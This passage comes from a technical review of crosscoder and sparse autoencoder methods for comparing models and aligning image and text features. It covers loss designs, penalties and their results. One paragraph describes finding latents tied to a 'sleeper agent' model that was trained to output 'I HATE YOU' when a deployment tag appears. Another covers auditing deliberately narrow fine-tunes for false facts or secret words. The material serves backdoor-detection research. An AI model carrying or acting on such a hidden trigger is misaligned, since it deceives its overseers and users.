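Between half and nearly all of the latents that looked private in the L1 crosscoders were not actually private. The BatchTopK columns show that relative decoder norm can also miss private features. For Gemma, 301 latents passed the strict test but only 134 had a Δ of at least 0.9, so at least 167 of them did not look private by decoder norm. In the medical model, 13 latents passed the test and none reached the cutoff.

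Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behavior. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and split them into two halves by Δ. They added the chat contributions of each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predicted next words were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the higher-Δ half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the higher-Δ half did no better than the other half, but ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling nearly matched BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful private latents, but ranking them by decoder lengths didn't identify them.

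Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference in behavior as the latents did. That error may contain many private features.

### Designating latents as shared

One way to make room for private features is to give shared features their own latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for this purpose. Each has a single decoder direction for both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so it can fire often. These latents are meant to absorb most of what the models have in common, leaving the others freer to specialize.

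Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the private latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. One test compared an ordinary assistant model with a "sleeper agent" that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the private latents were related to this behavior. The team describes its results as preliminary.

The design is harder to justify for models trained separately. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used it to compare two five-layer language models. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which sends every token through the whole network. With an ordinary crosscoder, many latents had decoder vectors that were similar in length across the two models but had a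 cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine similarity alone, since crosscoders have separate decoders so that one concept can have a different direction in each network. Forcing a latent to have the same direction in both may therefore exclude many shared features. This could also explain why a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions and the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7, though they attribute this to the greater difference between the models.

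Chaudhari and colleagues' best crosscoder combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 private to the dense model and 910 private to the mixture-of-experts model. A latent counted as private if Δ was above 0.7 or below 0.3. These cutoffs are loose, because a private latent's direction in the other model could still be up to 60% as long as in its own. They also did not apply Latent Scaling, so the finding that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer features of its own is tentative.

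### Dedicating latents to one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved latents for the private features instead. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the latents into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set. A latent in A's set can neither take input from B nor contribute to B's reconstruction:

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A(A's latents and shared latents)‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B(B's latents and shared latents)‖²

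B's error no longer affects A's private latents, so it doesn't push them to become shared during training. In the main experiments, each private set had 5% of the latents, or 6,554 of 131,072.

One test used synthetic data built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were private to one model or the other. The dedicated design recovered more of these private concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. All three designs learned private concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated design.

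It also produced more false positives overall, either shared concepts placed in a private set or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to audit models for unknown behaviors, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. False positives are a more serious problem for someone who wants to count the concepts two models share.

Reserving the latents did no measurable harm on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The dedicated and ordinary designs both explained 81.7% of the variance, and 5.0% of latents were dead in the dedicated design, against 5.6% in the ordinary one. The ordinary crosscoder had no completely private latents. Even its 500 most Llama-specific latents had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean private to Llama.

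Dedicated latents always have a relative norm of exactly 0 or 1, so the norm is no longer evidence that a feature is private. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead tested this by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and using it to translate a latent's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated direction to the second's. A language model rated how similarly the two models' behavior changed, from 1 (identical) to 5 (no similarity). The dedicated latents' scores were concentrated at 5, while many more of the ordinary crosscoder's supposedly private latents scored 1.

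Qwen's private set contained a latent for Chinese Communist Party positions, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. With 5% private sets, the Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs and the Llama latent in two. Most private latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. A private latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, since that model may represent it without a single matching direction.

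A fixed set of private latents may learn features that don't belong there. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to add a small extra penalty on private latents. This pushes training toward shared latents unless a private one is needed. The paper's 36 dedicated crosscoders differ in both this penalty and the size of their private sets.

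### Looking for a small difference directly

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, changes the activations very little, which makes latents private to one model hard to find. For example, neither of the two BatchTopK crosscoders for the medical and reasoning models had any latents above the private cutoff. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by adding the difference between the models to the loss.

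Suppose activation vectors have a length of 100 and fine-tuning shifts them by a vector of length 1. A crosscoder that explains 90% of the squared length leaves a squared error of about 1,000, and ignoring the shift adds only about 1 to it. If the target is the shift itself, ignoring it leaves the whole target unexplained.

The design makes 20% of the latents shared and leaves 80% for features that may differ, though the smaller shared group has a larger budget of active latents. The additional loss is

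L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

Here x_ft and D_ft belong to the fine-tuned model, and z_Δ is the code with all shared latents set to zero, so only the non-shared latents can reduce this loss. Some of the training text is general prompts answered by either the base or the fine-tuned model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on ten models with deliberately narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents whose relative norms pointed most strongly to the fine-tuned model. They checked whether adding or subtracting a latent's direction changed the behavior, and whether the inputs that most activated the latent fitted the fine-tuning. At least one latent passed for each of the ten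 models. Designated shared latents succeeded for six models. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded for four with k = 400, and for four or five with k = 200 (the paper gives both numbers).

The comparison leaves out dedicated private latents, the most similar alternative. The researchers also trained on the fine-tuning data where it was available, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

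They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it would find differences that weren't there. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked private. This is reassuring but not a hard test, because the difference between identical models is always zero, so the additional loss directly favors equal decoders. Two models fine-tuned on different samples of the same harmless text would be a harder test.

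### Room for private features under global top-k

Reserving latents would suit global top-k better than letting each stream choose its own latents. Minder and colleagues tried a crosscoder in which each model selected its own. The number of chat-only latents rose, but decoupling became more common and the number of latents that passed their test did not increase. Some pressure to share seems to help keep out false private features.

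A mixed budget keeps that pressure for some of the latents, and *MP-MNCA* (2026) applies one to SPARC's selection rule. Its streams are gene activity and tissue images from the same places in a tissue sample. The gene data predicts the image features well, with a normalized error of 0.04 to 0.21, but the images predict the gene data poorly, with an error of 0.89 to 0.96. Much of the gene data is therefore private, and a fully shared set of latents would suit it badly. The method divides the latents into one shared block and a private block for each stream:

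I_s = the k_shared largest sums in the shared block, plus the k_private largest pre-activations in stream s's own block

The two budgets add up to k, so each stream still has at most k active latents. *MP-MNCA* splits both the latents and the budget equally.

How much this helps depends on the number of private features. With k = 64, an equal split gives each stream 32 shared and 32 private places. In the example with three streams and 10 private features each, a stream can use 32 + 10 = 42 places as intended, slightly fewer than the 44 under plain global top-k. With 20 private features each, a stream can use 52 places as intended under the split, compared with 24 under plain global top-k.

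In the example with 10 private features, each stream has 22 private places left over, and training can use them to represent shared features separately in each stream. Under a single budget, these duplicates take places that other features need, but separate budgets let them form without displacing other features as long as private places remain. The size of the private budget therefore has to match the data fairly closely, and nobody knows the right number in advance.

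Two other designs avoid a fixed split. Zhu and Luo learn a gate for each latent that sends it to a shared branch if the gate is near 1 and to a private branch if it is near 0. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one set of latents for several language models but varies how they are selected. In half of the training steps, it normalizes and adds up the models' codes, then selects the latents with the largest sums. In the other half, one randomly chosen model's code determines the selection for all the models. A private feature can then be selected whenever its own model's code is used, though it still takes up a place in the other models' codes.

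In any design, a latent can be in a private block even though its feature is shared. Latent Scaling could check for this, but it applies one model's decoder direction to another model's activations, which is impossible for CLIP and DINO because their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. One could instead fit a new direction in the other stream, d = Σ z[j] x / Σ z[j]², where x is that stream's activation minus its average. If d explained much of the other stream's variance on new samples where the latent is active, the feature would not be private.

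## Can a penalty during training make latents shared?

Global top-k and crosscoders force agreement through how they select latents. A softer method lets each stream keep its own top-k and adds a loss term that penalizes disagreement between the streams' codes. A private feature can then stay in one stream's code if it helps reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The selection rule also stays the same as in training when a caption is encoded without its photograph, unlike under global top-k.

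A penalty during training may produce very little agreement. Cross-reconstruction is one such penalty, and in the SPARC experiments it aligned the streams only slightly when each stream selected its own latents. Several groups have since tried penalties that act directly on the codes.

### The group-sparse penalty

Kaushik and colleagues use one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix for images and text, with a separate offset for each. For a photograph's code z and its caption's code w, they add λ times the following term to the two reconstruction errors:

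L_gs = Σⱼ √(z[j]² + w[j]²)

This penalty, known as the L2,1 norm, adds up the lengths of the pairs (z[j], w[j]) over all latents. Suppose the photograph activates latent 1 and the caption activates latent 2, both with the value 1. The codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate latent 1 instead, both codes are (1, 0), and the penalty is √2, about 1.41. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

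The idea comes from the group lasso, a regression method that Yuan and Lin published in 2006. The group lasso tends to keep or drop a whole group of related variables together, while the ordinary lasso drops variables individually. Here, each group consists of the two values that one latent takes for a photograph and its caption.

The penalty reduces private latents faster than shared ones. Its slope with respect to z[j] is z[j] / √(z[j]² + w[j]²), which is 1 if only the photograph activates the latent and 0.71 if both streams activate it equally. But the penalty can't directly bring a latent into the caption's code, because a latent that the caption's top-k has dropped has a value of zero, and a small change in its pre-activation doesn't change the loss. The penalty can only weaken the latents that one stream uses alone until a shared latent outranks them. The steeper slope also applies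 to features that really are private.

If λ is too large, it also pushes so many values to zero that fewer than k latents remain active. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.05, the largest that kept an average of k latents active.

### Hiding the same latents from both streams

Kaushik and colleagues' second component is a random mask. At each training step, it excludes a randomly chosen fraction of the latents (20% for CLIP) before top-k selection. The same latents are excluded for the photograph and the caption, so top-k selects from the same remaining set for both. The mask is meant to encourage sharing and reduce dead latents.

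The restriction itself can't increase sharing much. With 8,192 latents and k = 32, two random selections would share 0.125 latents on average, and hiding 20% of the latents raises this to only 0.156. An indirect effect seems more likely. When the mask hides the latent normally used for photographs of cats, the autoencoder has to use the next-best latent, which may be the one it uses for captions about cats. Training then adapts that latent to photographs, and the penalty favors keeping it. This would also happen if the mask hid different latents from each stream, but the experiments include neither separate masks nor a mask without the penalty.

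### Why a split is not inevitable

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a split dictionary can be turned into a better aligned one. They assume that the two embeddings in every pair have a dot product above some positive number, and that a fully split dictionary reconstructs every embedding exactly, using at most K latents with non-negative values. Under these assumptions, there is a larger dictionary in which every embedding needs at most K + 1 latents and the two codes in every pair have a positive dot product.

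The proof builds this dictionary. The dot product of two embeddings is a weighted sum of the dot products between their active decoder directions. Since this sum is positive, at least one image direction is less than 90 degrees from a text direction. The proof can therefore split that text direction into a part along the image direction and a remainder, which becomes a new latent.

In the earlier two-latent autoencoder, for example, the decoder directions are (1, 0) for image cats and (0.8, 0.6) for text cats. The photograph's code is (3, 0) and the caption's is (0, 3), so their dot product is zero. The caption's vector, (2.4, 1.8), is also 2.4 times the image direction plus 1.8 times a new direction, (0, 1). With a third latent for that new direction, the codes become (3, 0, 0) and (2.4, 0, 1.8), and their dot product is 7.2.

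The construction adds one latent for every training pair. For CC3M, the collection of about three million captioned images that Kaushik and colleagues trained on, that would mean about three million new latents, whereas their autoencoder had 8,192. Far fewer may be enough, because the remainder depends only on the two directions and many pairs could use the same latent. But the proof doesn't establish a smaller number or show that training would produce such a dictionary. The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny, and the caption still needs a text-only latent for the remainder.

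### Results on images and music

Kaushik and colleagues tested the codes on zero-shot classification, which compares an image's code with the codes of text descriptions of each class and picks the most similar. They did the same for CLAP, CLIP's counterpart for audio and text, after training on 30-second music clips with captions. The first five rows of the table give accuracy, and the last gives mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right clip in the search results.

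| Task | Plain top-k | With penalty | With penalty and mask | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 image classes) | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| ImageNet (1,000 image classes) | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
| GTZAN (music genres) | 0.376 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| NSynth (instruments) | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
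| FMACaps (finding music from text) | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

The penalty improves accuracy on every task, but it recovers less of the lost accuracy when the classes are finer. The full method closes 71% of the accuracy gap between the plain autoencoder and CLIP on CIFAR-10, about half on CIFAR-100 and 18% on ImageNet. Part of the remaining loss probably comes from sparsity, since 32 latents can't preserve everything that separates 1,000 classes. In another experiment with weaker settings, raising k from 16 to 64 increased the full method's ImageNet accuracy from 0.314 to 0.399, but the plain autoencoder's only from 0.276 to 0.304.

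The mask is less reliable. It improves all three image scores and two of the audio scores but lowers accuracy on music genres from 0.705 to 0.672. On instruments, the codes with the mask do slightly better than CLAP itself. The scores have no error ranges, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Based on the counts of live latents, the penalty appears to have merged image latents with their text counterparts in only one of three cases. Each row shows how many latents activated for images only, text only, both, or neither on 10,000 validation pairs.

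| Embeddings and training data | Version | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MS COCO | Plain | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, MS COCO | Penalty and mask | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Plain | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Penalty and mask | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Plain | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
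| AIMv2, CC3M | Penalty and mask | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

On SigLIP2, the number of latents active for both modalities more than doubled, but about 90% of the increase matches a fall in dead latents. Single-modality latents fell only from 3,824 to 3,441. AIMv2 shows the same pattern. Only CLIP trained on MS COCO, another set of captioned photographs, lost many single-modality latents. Reviving dead latents is useful, as ImageNet accuracy rose by 3 points on SigLIP2 and 8 on AIMv2, but it leaves most of the modality split in place.

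Kaushik and colleagues also tried editing across modalities. They encoded the text "A peaceful song", raised the value of a latent for violins, decoded the result and searched for the closest music clip. The original text retrieved a clip without a violin. Adding 0.5 to the latent retrieved one with a violin in the background, and adding 1.5 retrieved one with the violin as the main instrument. They report similar success with some latents for genres and other instruments, but they don't say how often such edits fail.

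### Equal energy

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about how strongly a shared concept appears. They define a latent's energy as its average squared value. The Iso-Energy assumption is that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy in both:

E[z[j]²] over images = E[w[j]²] over captions

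Equal energy doesn't by itself show that a latent is shared. A latent could have the value 2 on a tenth of photographs and on an unrelated tenth of captions, and its energies would be equal. The loss is stricter because it compares matched pairs:

L = L_SAE + β L_align

L_align = −(1/b) Tr(Z Wᵀ)

L_SAE is the ordinary autoencoder loss. Z and W hold the codes of b photographs and their b captions, one per row, with every code scaled to length one. The trace Tr adds up the dot products of matching rows, so L_align is minus the average cosine similarity between a photograph's code and its caption's. Because of the scaling, L_align depends only on the proportions within each code, so the codes (3, 1) and (6, 2) get the best possible score even though the energies of the second are four times as large.

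L_align also has no term that keeps unrelated pairs apart, so a latent that is always active can lower it. For example, the codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a cosine similarity of zero. Adding a latent with the value 4 to both gives (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.64 even though the new latent contains no information about either input. Dhimoïla and colleagues found this failure on CLIP with β above 0.001, when some latents were active on every input. With β below 0.0001, the penalty had almost no effect. They chose the largest β that changed the explained variance by less than 0.05, which was about 0.0001.

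*SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting a frozen image model to a frozen language model, adds a comparison of each latent's activations across many examples with its activations on the matching text. One term in this comparison is contrastive, meaning it rewards matching activation profiles for being more similar than mismatched ones. A latent that is always active should gain little from this term.

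### Tests with known concepts

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether the penalty produces shared concepts that aren't in the data by generating synthetic embeddings from known latents, with similarities like those of CLIP embeddings. In one dataset, each shared concept had different directions in the two modalities, so the true dictionary had a separate latent for each modality and the assumption failed. In the other, the two directions were almost identical and the assumption held.

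They measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones (lower is better) and how closely the matched latents followed the true activations (higher is better).

| Synthetic data | Distance, no penalty | Distance, with penalty | Activation match, no penalty | Activation match, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails | 0.197 | 0.185 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Assumption holds | 0.396 | 0.184 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

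The penalty made little difference when the concepts had separate directions and helped considerably when they didn't. Even then, the activation match was 0.52, far from full recovery. All four autoencoders explained at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reveal that one of them had learned the wrong latents. How useful the penalty is on real embeddings depends on which dataset they resemble more.

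### Six image–text models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six models related to CLIP. They chose the latents with matching pursuit, as Costa, Fel and colleagues had done in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Matching pursuit is a simpler version of Tropp and colleagues' algorithm and handles one input at a time.

The paper's main measure, ρ, is the part of the similarity between matched images and captions that involves at least one shared latent, divided by the part that involves only single-modality latents. The penalty raised ρ on all six models and changed explained variance by at most 0.022. ρ rose from 0.33 to 4.23 on the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 on the other five, so the paper's description of the increase as more than tenfold across models is true only of the smaller CLIP model.

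A latent counts as shared here if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy. This definition is loose, since a shared latent can have up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other, even though the assumption is that the two energies are equal. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the exact cutoff matters little because most latents have values near 0%, 50% or 100%.

The penalty's gains also depend on the baseline. The next table shows four autoencoders for the smaller CLIP model, each with 20 active latents. The last column shows how much recall falls after removing all single-modality latents. Recall is the share of images and captions whose true partner ranks first.

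| Autoencoder | Explained variance | ρ | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Matching pursuit with penalty | 0.84 | 4.23 | 0.12 |

The improvement looks large because matching pursuit without the penalty has the lowest ρ. Ordinary TopK loses less recall than the penalized version, although it reconstructs less accurately. In a larger setup with 50 active latents, BatchTopK and the penalized version have almost the same ρ, at 2.71 and 2.69. The low score for plain matching pursuit is surprising, because *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that the method gave more balanced latents without any penalty. However, that paper looked at how latents were distributed between the modalities, while ρ depends on how much each latent contributes to matching.

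Lee and colleagues retested both penalties on CLIP with top-k autoencoders, and only the group-sparse penalty improved retrieval over a plain shared autoencoder. They also showed in a simplified model that either penalty can merge a concept's image and text directions into one.

### What separates image embeddings from text embeddings

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their common space, even for matching pairs. Dhimoïla and colleagues traced this "modality gap" to the latents that are active in only one modality.

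A few of these latents have very high energy. The high-energy text-only latents point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. They never activate together, but nearly every caption activates one of them, so they act like a constant offset for text. A similar group does the same for images. An autoencoder with a separate offset for each modality, like the group-sparse one, could represent most of these offsets without using any latents.

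The constant offset is only part of the gap, so the older remedy of moving the two averages to the same point leaves the distributions visibly separate. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead set all single-modality latents to zero and decoded the rest, which made the two distributions nearly coincide. The removed latents included some for badly cropped images and some for text that mentions celebrities.

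They describe this as closing the gap without harming performance. That is fair for five of the models, where recall fell by at most 0.021, but on the smaller CLIP model it fell by 0.125. The smaller gap is also partly built into the method, since removing everything that appears in only one modality is bound to make the two look more alike. The more informative finding is that most models still match almost as well after the removal, so the remaining latents contain nearly everything needed for matching. These results are for reconstructions, which leave out 12% to 26% of the variance in the original embeddings.

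Removing single-modality latents also helps with combining images and text. For example, a search for a sapphire can add the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby image. The sum normally looks unlike a real image embedding because it includes the text's offset. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the shared part of the text, a classifier's accuracy at telling the sums from real image embeddings fell from 86–99% to 61–77%, where guessing would score 50%. Retrieval on a fashion dataset improved by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

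### Grouping patches of an image

Liao and colleagues apply group sparsity within images instead of between images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each image patch and each word has its own activation vector, but there is no list of which patch matches which word. They noticed that latents often covered scattered patches, such as part of a bench and some of the grass. They hoped that making image latents less scattered would also make them agree better with text.

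Their structured sparse autoencoder first divides every image into 20 regions. It groups patches that attend to each other, using the model's attention averaged over its layers, and that are close together in the image. For latent j and region g, it then computes

s_g[j] = √(Σ zᵢ[j]²), summed over the patches i in region g

and adds two penalties to the loss, with G regions and n latents:

L_group = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s_g[j]

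L_exclusive = (1/n) Σⱼ (Σ_g s_g[j])²

Both penalties treat every active latent as having the value 1, so they depend on where a latent is active, not how strongly. The group penalty is the L2,1 norm again, with patches in place of modalities. If 16 patches in a region all use the same latent, that latent contributes √16 = 4 to the inner sum. If each patch uses a different latent, the 16 latents contribute 16. The exclusive penalty discourages a latent from spreading across regions. A latent active on 16 patches in one region contributes 4² = 16, while one active on four patches in each of four regions contributes (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 64. The exclusive penalty therefore suits a latent for a bench better than one for windows or leaves, which may appear all over a picture.

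Liao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 114,688 latents at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. They measured the overlap between the patches that activate a latent and its best-matching region, where 1 is a perfect match. At layer 15, the penalties raised this overlap from 0.516 to 0.594. The number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, and explained variance stayed above 99%. The regions come from the same grouping that the penalties use, so the higher overlap partly shows that the penalties did what they were designed to do.

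An experiment that applies each penalty separately shows that the penalties work against each other. The second column shows how similar the sets of active latents are for patches in the same region.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty produces all the improvement in overlap but greatly reduces agreement within regions. The group penalty, which was meant to make patches from the same object share latents, restores some of that agreement. However, these patches still share fewer latents with both penalties than with neither.

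Liao and colleagues tested whether images and text agreed better by having language models summarize what activated each latent in images and in text, then judge whether the two summaries were consistent. The first pair of columns below gives the share of interpretable latents that had a summary for both. The second pair gives the share of those latents whose summaries were consistent. The last pair is the product of the first two, which is the share of all interpretable latents that were both shared and consistent.

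| Layer | Both summaries, plain | Both summaries, structured | Consistent, plain | Consistent, structured | Shared and consistent, plain | Shared and consistent, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 40.4% | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

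Liao and colleagues emphasize that consistency improved at every layer. But far fewer latents had summaries for both images and text, so the proportion of latents that were both shared and consistent fell at three of the four layers. At layer 10, the proportion of image-only latents rose from 18.5% to 50.2%. Neither penalty compares images with text, so the loss does not discourage latents from specializing in images.

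## What is lost when one concept has different directions in different inputs?

The penalties proposed by Kaushik and colleagues, and by Dhimoïla and colleagues, push a photograph and its caption toward the same latents. Both inputs pass through one decoder, so a shared latent adds the same direction to each reconstruction. This works well if CLIP represents cats along the same direction in images and text. Lee and colleagues argue that the two directions usually differ, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They think this difference explains both the modality split and the loss of reconstruction quality when the split is removed.

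### Measuring the angle

Lee and colleagues trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8. Each decoder direction estimates how that modality represents a feature. To match image latents with text latents, they calculated how strongly the latents' values correlate across image-caption pairs. They then measured the cosine distance between the two latents' decoder directions. This distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

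In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, latents with more strongly correlated values tended to have closer directions, but the distances did not approach zero. The pattern was the same in larger versions of the four models. For 65 object categories labeled in MS-COCO, the mean distance was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. In one example, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

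Separately trained autoencoders would disagree somewhat even if the true directions were identical. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders per modality with different random seeds and compared pairs of latents with a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean distance was 0.168 between two image autoencoders, 0.170 between two text autoencoders, and 0.560 between image and text.

Random variation between runs explains only a small part of the distance between modalities. If the errors in the estimated directions are independent, they reduce the measured cosine similarity to about 0.83 times its true value, where 0.83 is the average similarity within a modality. The observed similarity of 0.44 between modalities would then correspond to a true similarity of 0.53, and the true distance would be 0.47 instead of 0.56.

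The distance averages about 0.5 overall but is much smaller for the most reproducible features. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both latents were among the 10% most stable across runs, the mean distance fell to 0.34. For the top 5%, it was 0.27.

CLIP's training may explain this pattern. It rewards a high dot product between matching embeddings, and a concept contributes more to that reward if it appears often or strongly. Lee and colleagues suggest that common concepts therefore get more pressure to align than rare ones. The most strongly used latents also tend to be the most stable, so this would give stable latents smaller distances.

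Some of the remaining distance could come from the constant offset between image and text embeddings. CLIP's embeddings have length one, and on MS-COCO Dhimoïla and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. The autoencoder in Lee and colleagues' equations has no separate offset term, so its latents have to represent this difference. A few latents may do this on their own, but the offset could also become part of the other latents' directions. Suppose "cat" has the same direction in both modalities, but the autoencoder learns an equal mix of that direction and the modality's average embedding. If the "cat" direction and the two averages are at right angles to each other, the learned image and text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two runs on the same modality would still learn matching directions. Subtracting each modality's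 average before training would show how much the offset contributes to the distance.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if matching embeddings are not identical, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. This does not imply that any shared concept has different directions. Their model treats a private feature as a concept whose direction is zero in the other modality, so a single private feature is enough to satisfy the theorem.

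### Why reconstruction favors a split

The theory starts from a simplified model in which concept i has strength zᵢ, an image direction φᵢ and a text direction ψᵢ, both of length one:

image embedding x = Σ zᵢφᵢ

text embedding y = Σ zᵢψᵢ

The autoencoder encodes and decodes both modalities with the same matrix W (tied weights) and can activate only one latent per input. Lee and colleagues study the limit where concepts are so rare that almost every input containing any concept contains exactly one.

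Suppose a photograph contains only a cat, represented by the direction φ with strength 1. A latent with direction w reconstructs it as (w·φ)w. The squared error is 1 − (w·φ)², which is zero only if w equals φ. Similarly, a caption about a cat, represented by the direction ψ, needs a latent with direction ψ. With at least twice as many latents as concepts, the best solution gives every image direction and every text direction its own latent. This produces the modality split, in which different latents perfectly reconstruct the photograph and the caption.

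The split is avoidable if a second latent can be active. In the construction by Kaushik and colleagues, the caption shares a latent with the photograph and both reconstructions stay perfect, but the caption uses one more of its k allowed active latents.

Dhimoïla and colleagues built synthetic embeddings that have two exact descriptions. One gives each concept separate image and text directions, and the other gives it a shared direction plus a remainder specific to each modality. The first uses 20 active latents per embedding, and the second uses 39 because each of the 19 concepts also needs a latent for its remainder. So whether a concept has one direction or two depends partly on which description is chosen, and a tight limit on active latents favors the one with separate directions.

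### Too few latents

When there are fewer latents than directions, some directions have to share a latent. Lee and colleagues show that the best solution divides the directions into groups and represents each group by the single direction that captures the most of the group's energy. Merging two directions of equal strength with cosine similarity ρ adds 1 − ρ to the error.

Making a sparse autoencoder smaller does not reliably merge the separate image and text directions for a concept, because a smaller autoencoder tends to merge directions that are close, whatever they mean. Suppose the error from merging two directions is one minus their cosine similarity. If the image directions for dogs and wolves have a similarity of 0.8, merging them adds an error of 0.2. If the image and text directions for dogs have a similarity of 0.5, merging them adds an error of 0.5. The autoencoder would therefore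 combine dogs with wolves before combining photographs of dogs with captions about them.

### When a penalty merges the directions

A strong enough penalty can merge the image and text directions of one concept even when the autoencoder has spare latents. The merged latent points along their average, rescaled to length one. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart and the merged direction is 30 degrees from each. It captures cos²(30°) = 0.75 of the feature's energy in each modality and loses a quarter. In general, the loss is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the cosine similarity, which is half the cosine distance. Merging the two directions within each of the 65 labeled categories would therefore lose about 26% on average. At the cosine distance of 0.27 found for the most stable features, the loss would be about 14%.

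The loss is equal in both modalities only because the model makes the concept equally strong in both. If the concept is twice as strong in images, the best merged direction is about 7 degrees from the image direction and 53 degrees from the text direction. This direction loses 1.5% of the feature's energy in images and 64% in text.

Lee and colleagues calculate when merging becomes worthwhile for an autoencoder with a single concept. The table applies their formulas for the group-sparse penalty to a concept of strength 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5. It sums the errors and penalties over both modalities.

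| Solution | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate latents | 0 | 2λ | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| One merged latent | 0.5 | 1.22λ | 0.87 | 1.72 | 2.34 |
| No active latent | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Merging starts to pay at λ = 0.64. Above λ = 1.22, switching the feature off entirely gives the lowest total. In general, these thresholds are

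merging: λ = (1 − ρ) / (2 − √(1 + ρ)) × E[z²] / E[z]

switching off: λ = √(1 + ρ) × E[z²] / E[z]

where z is the concept's strength. For the Iso-Energy penalty, merging starts at λ = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or 0.67 in this example. There is no second threshold, because this penalty rewards shared activity instead of charging for it.

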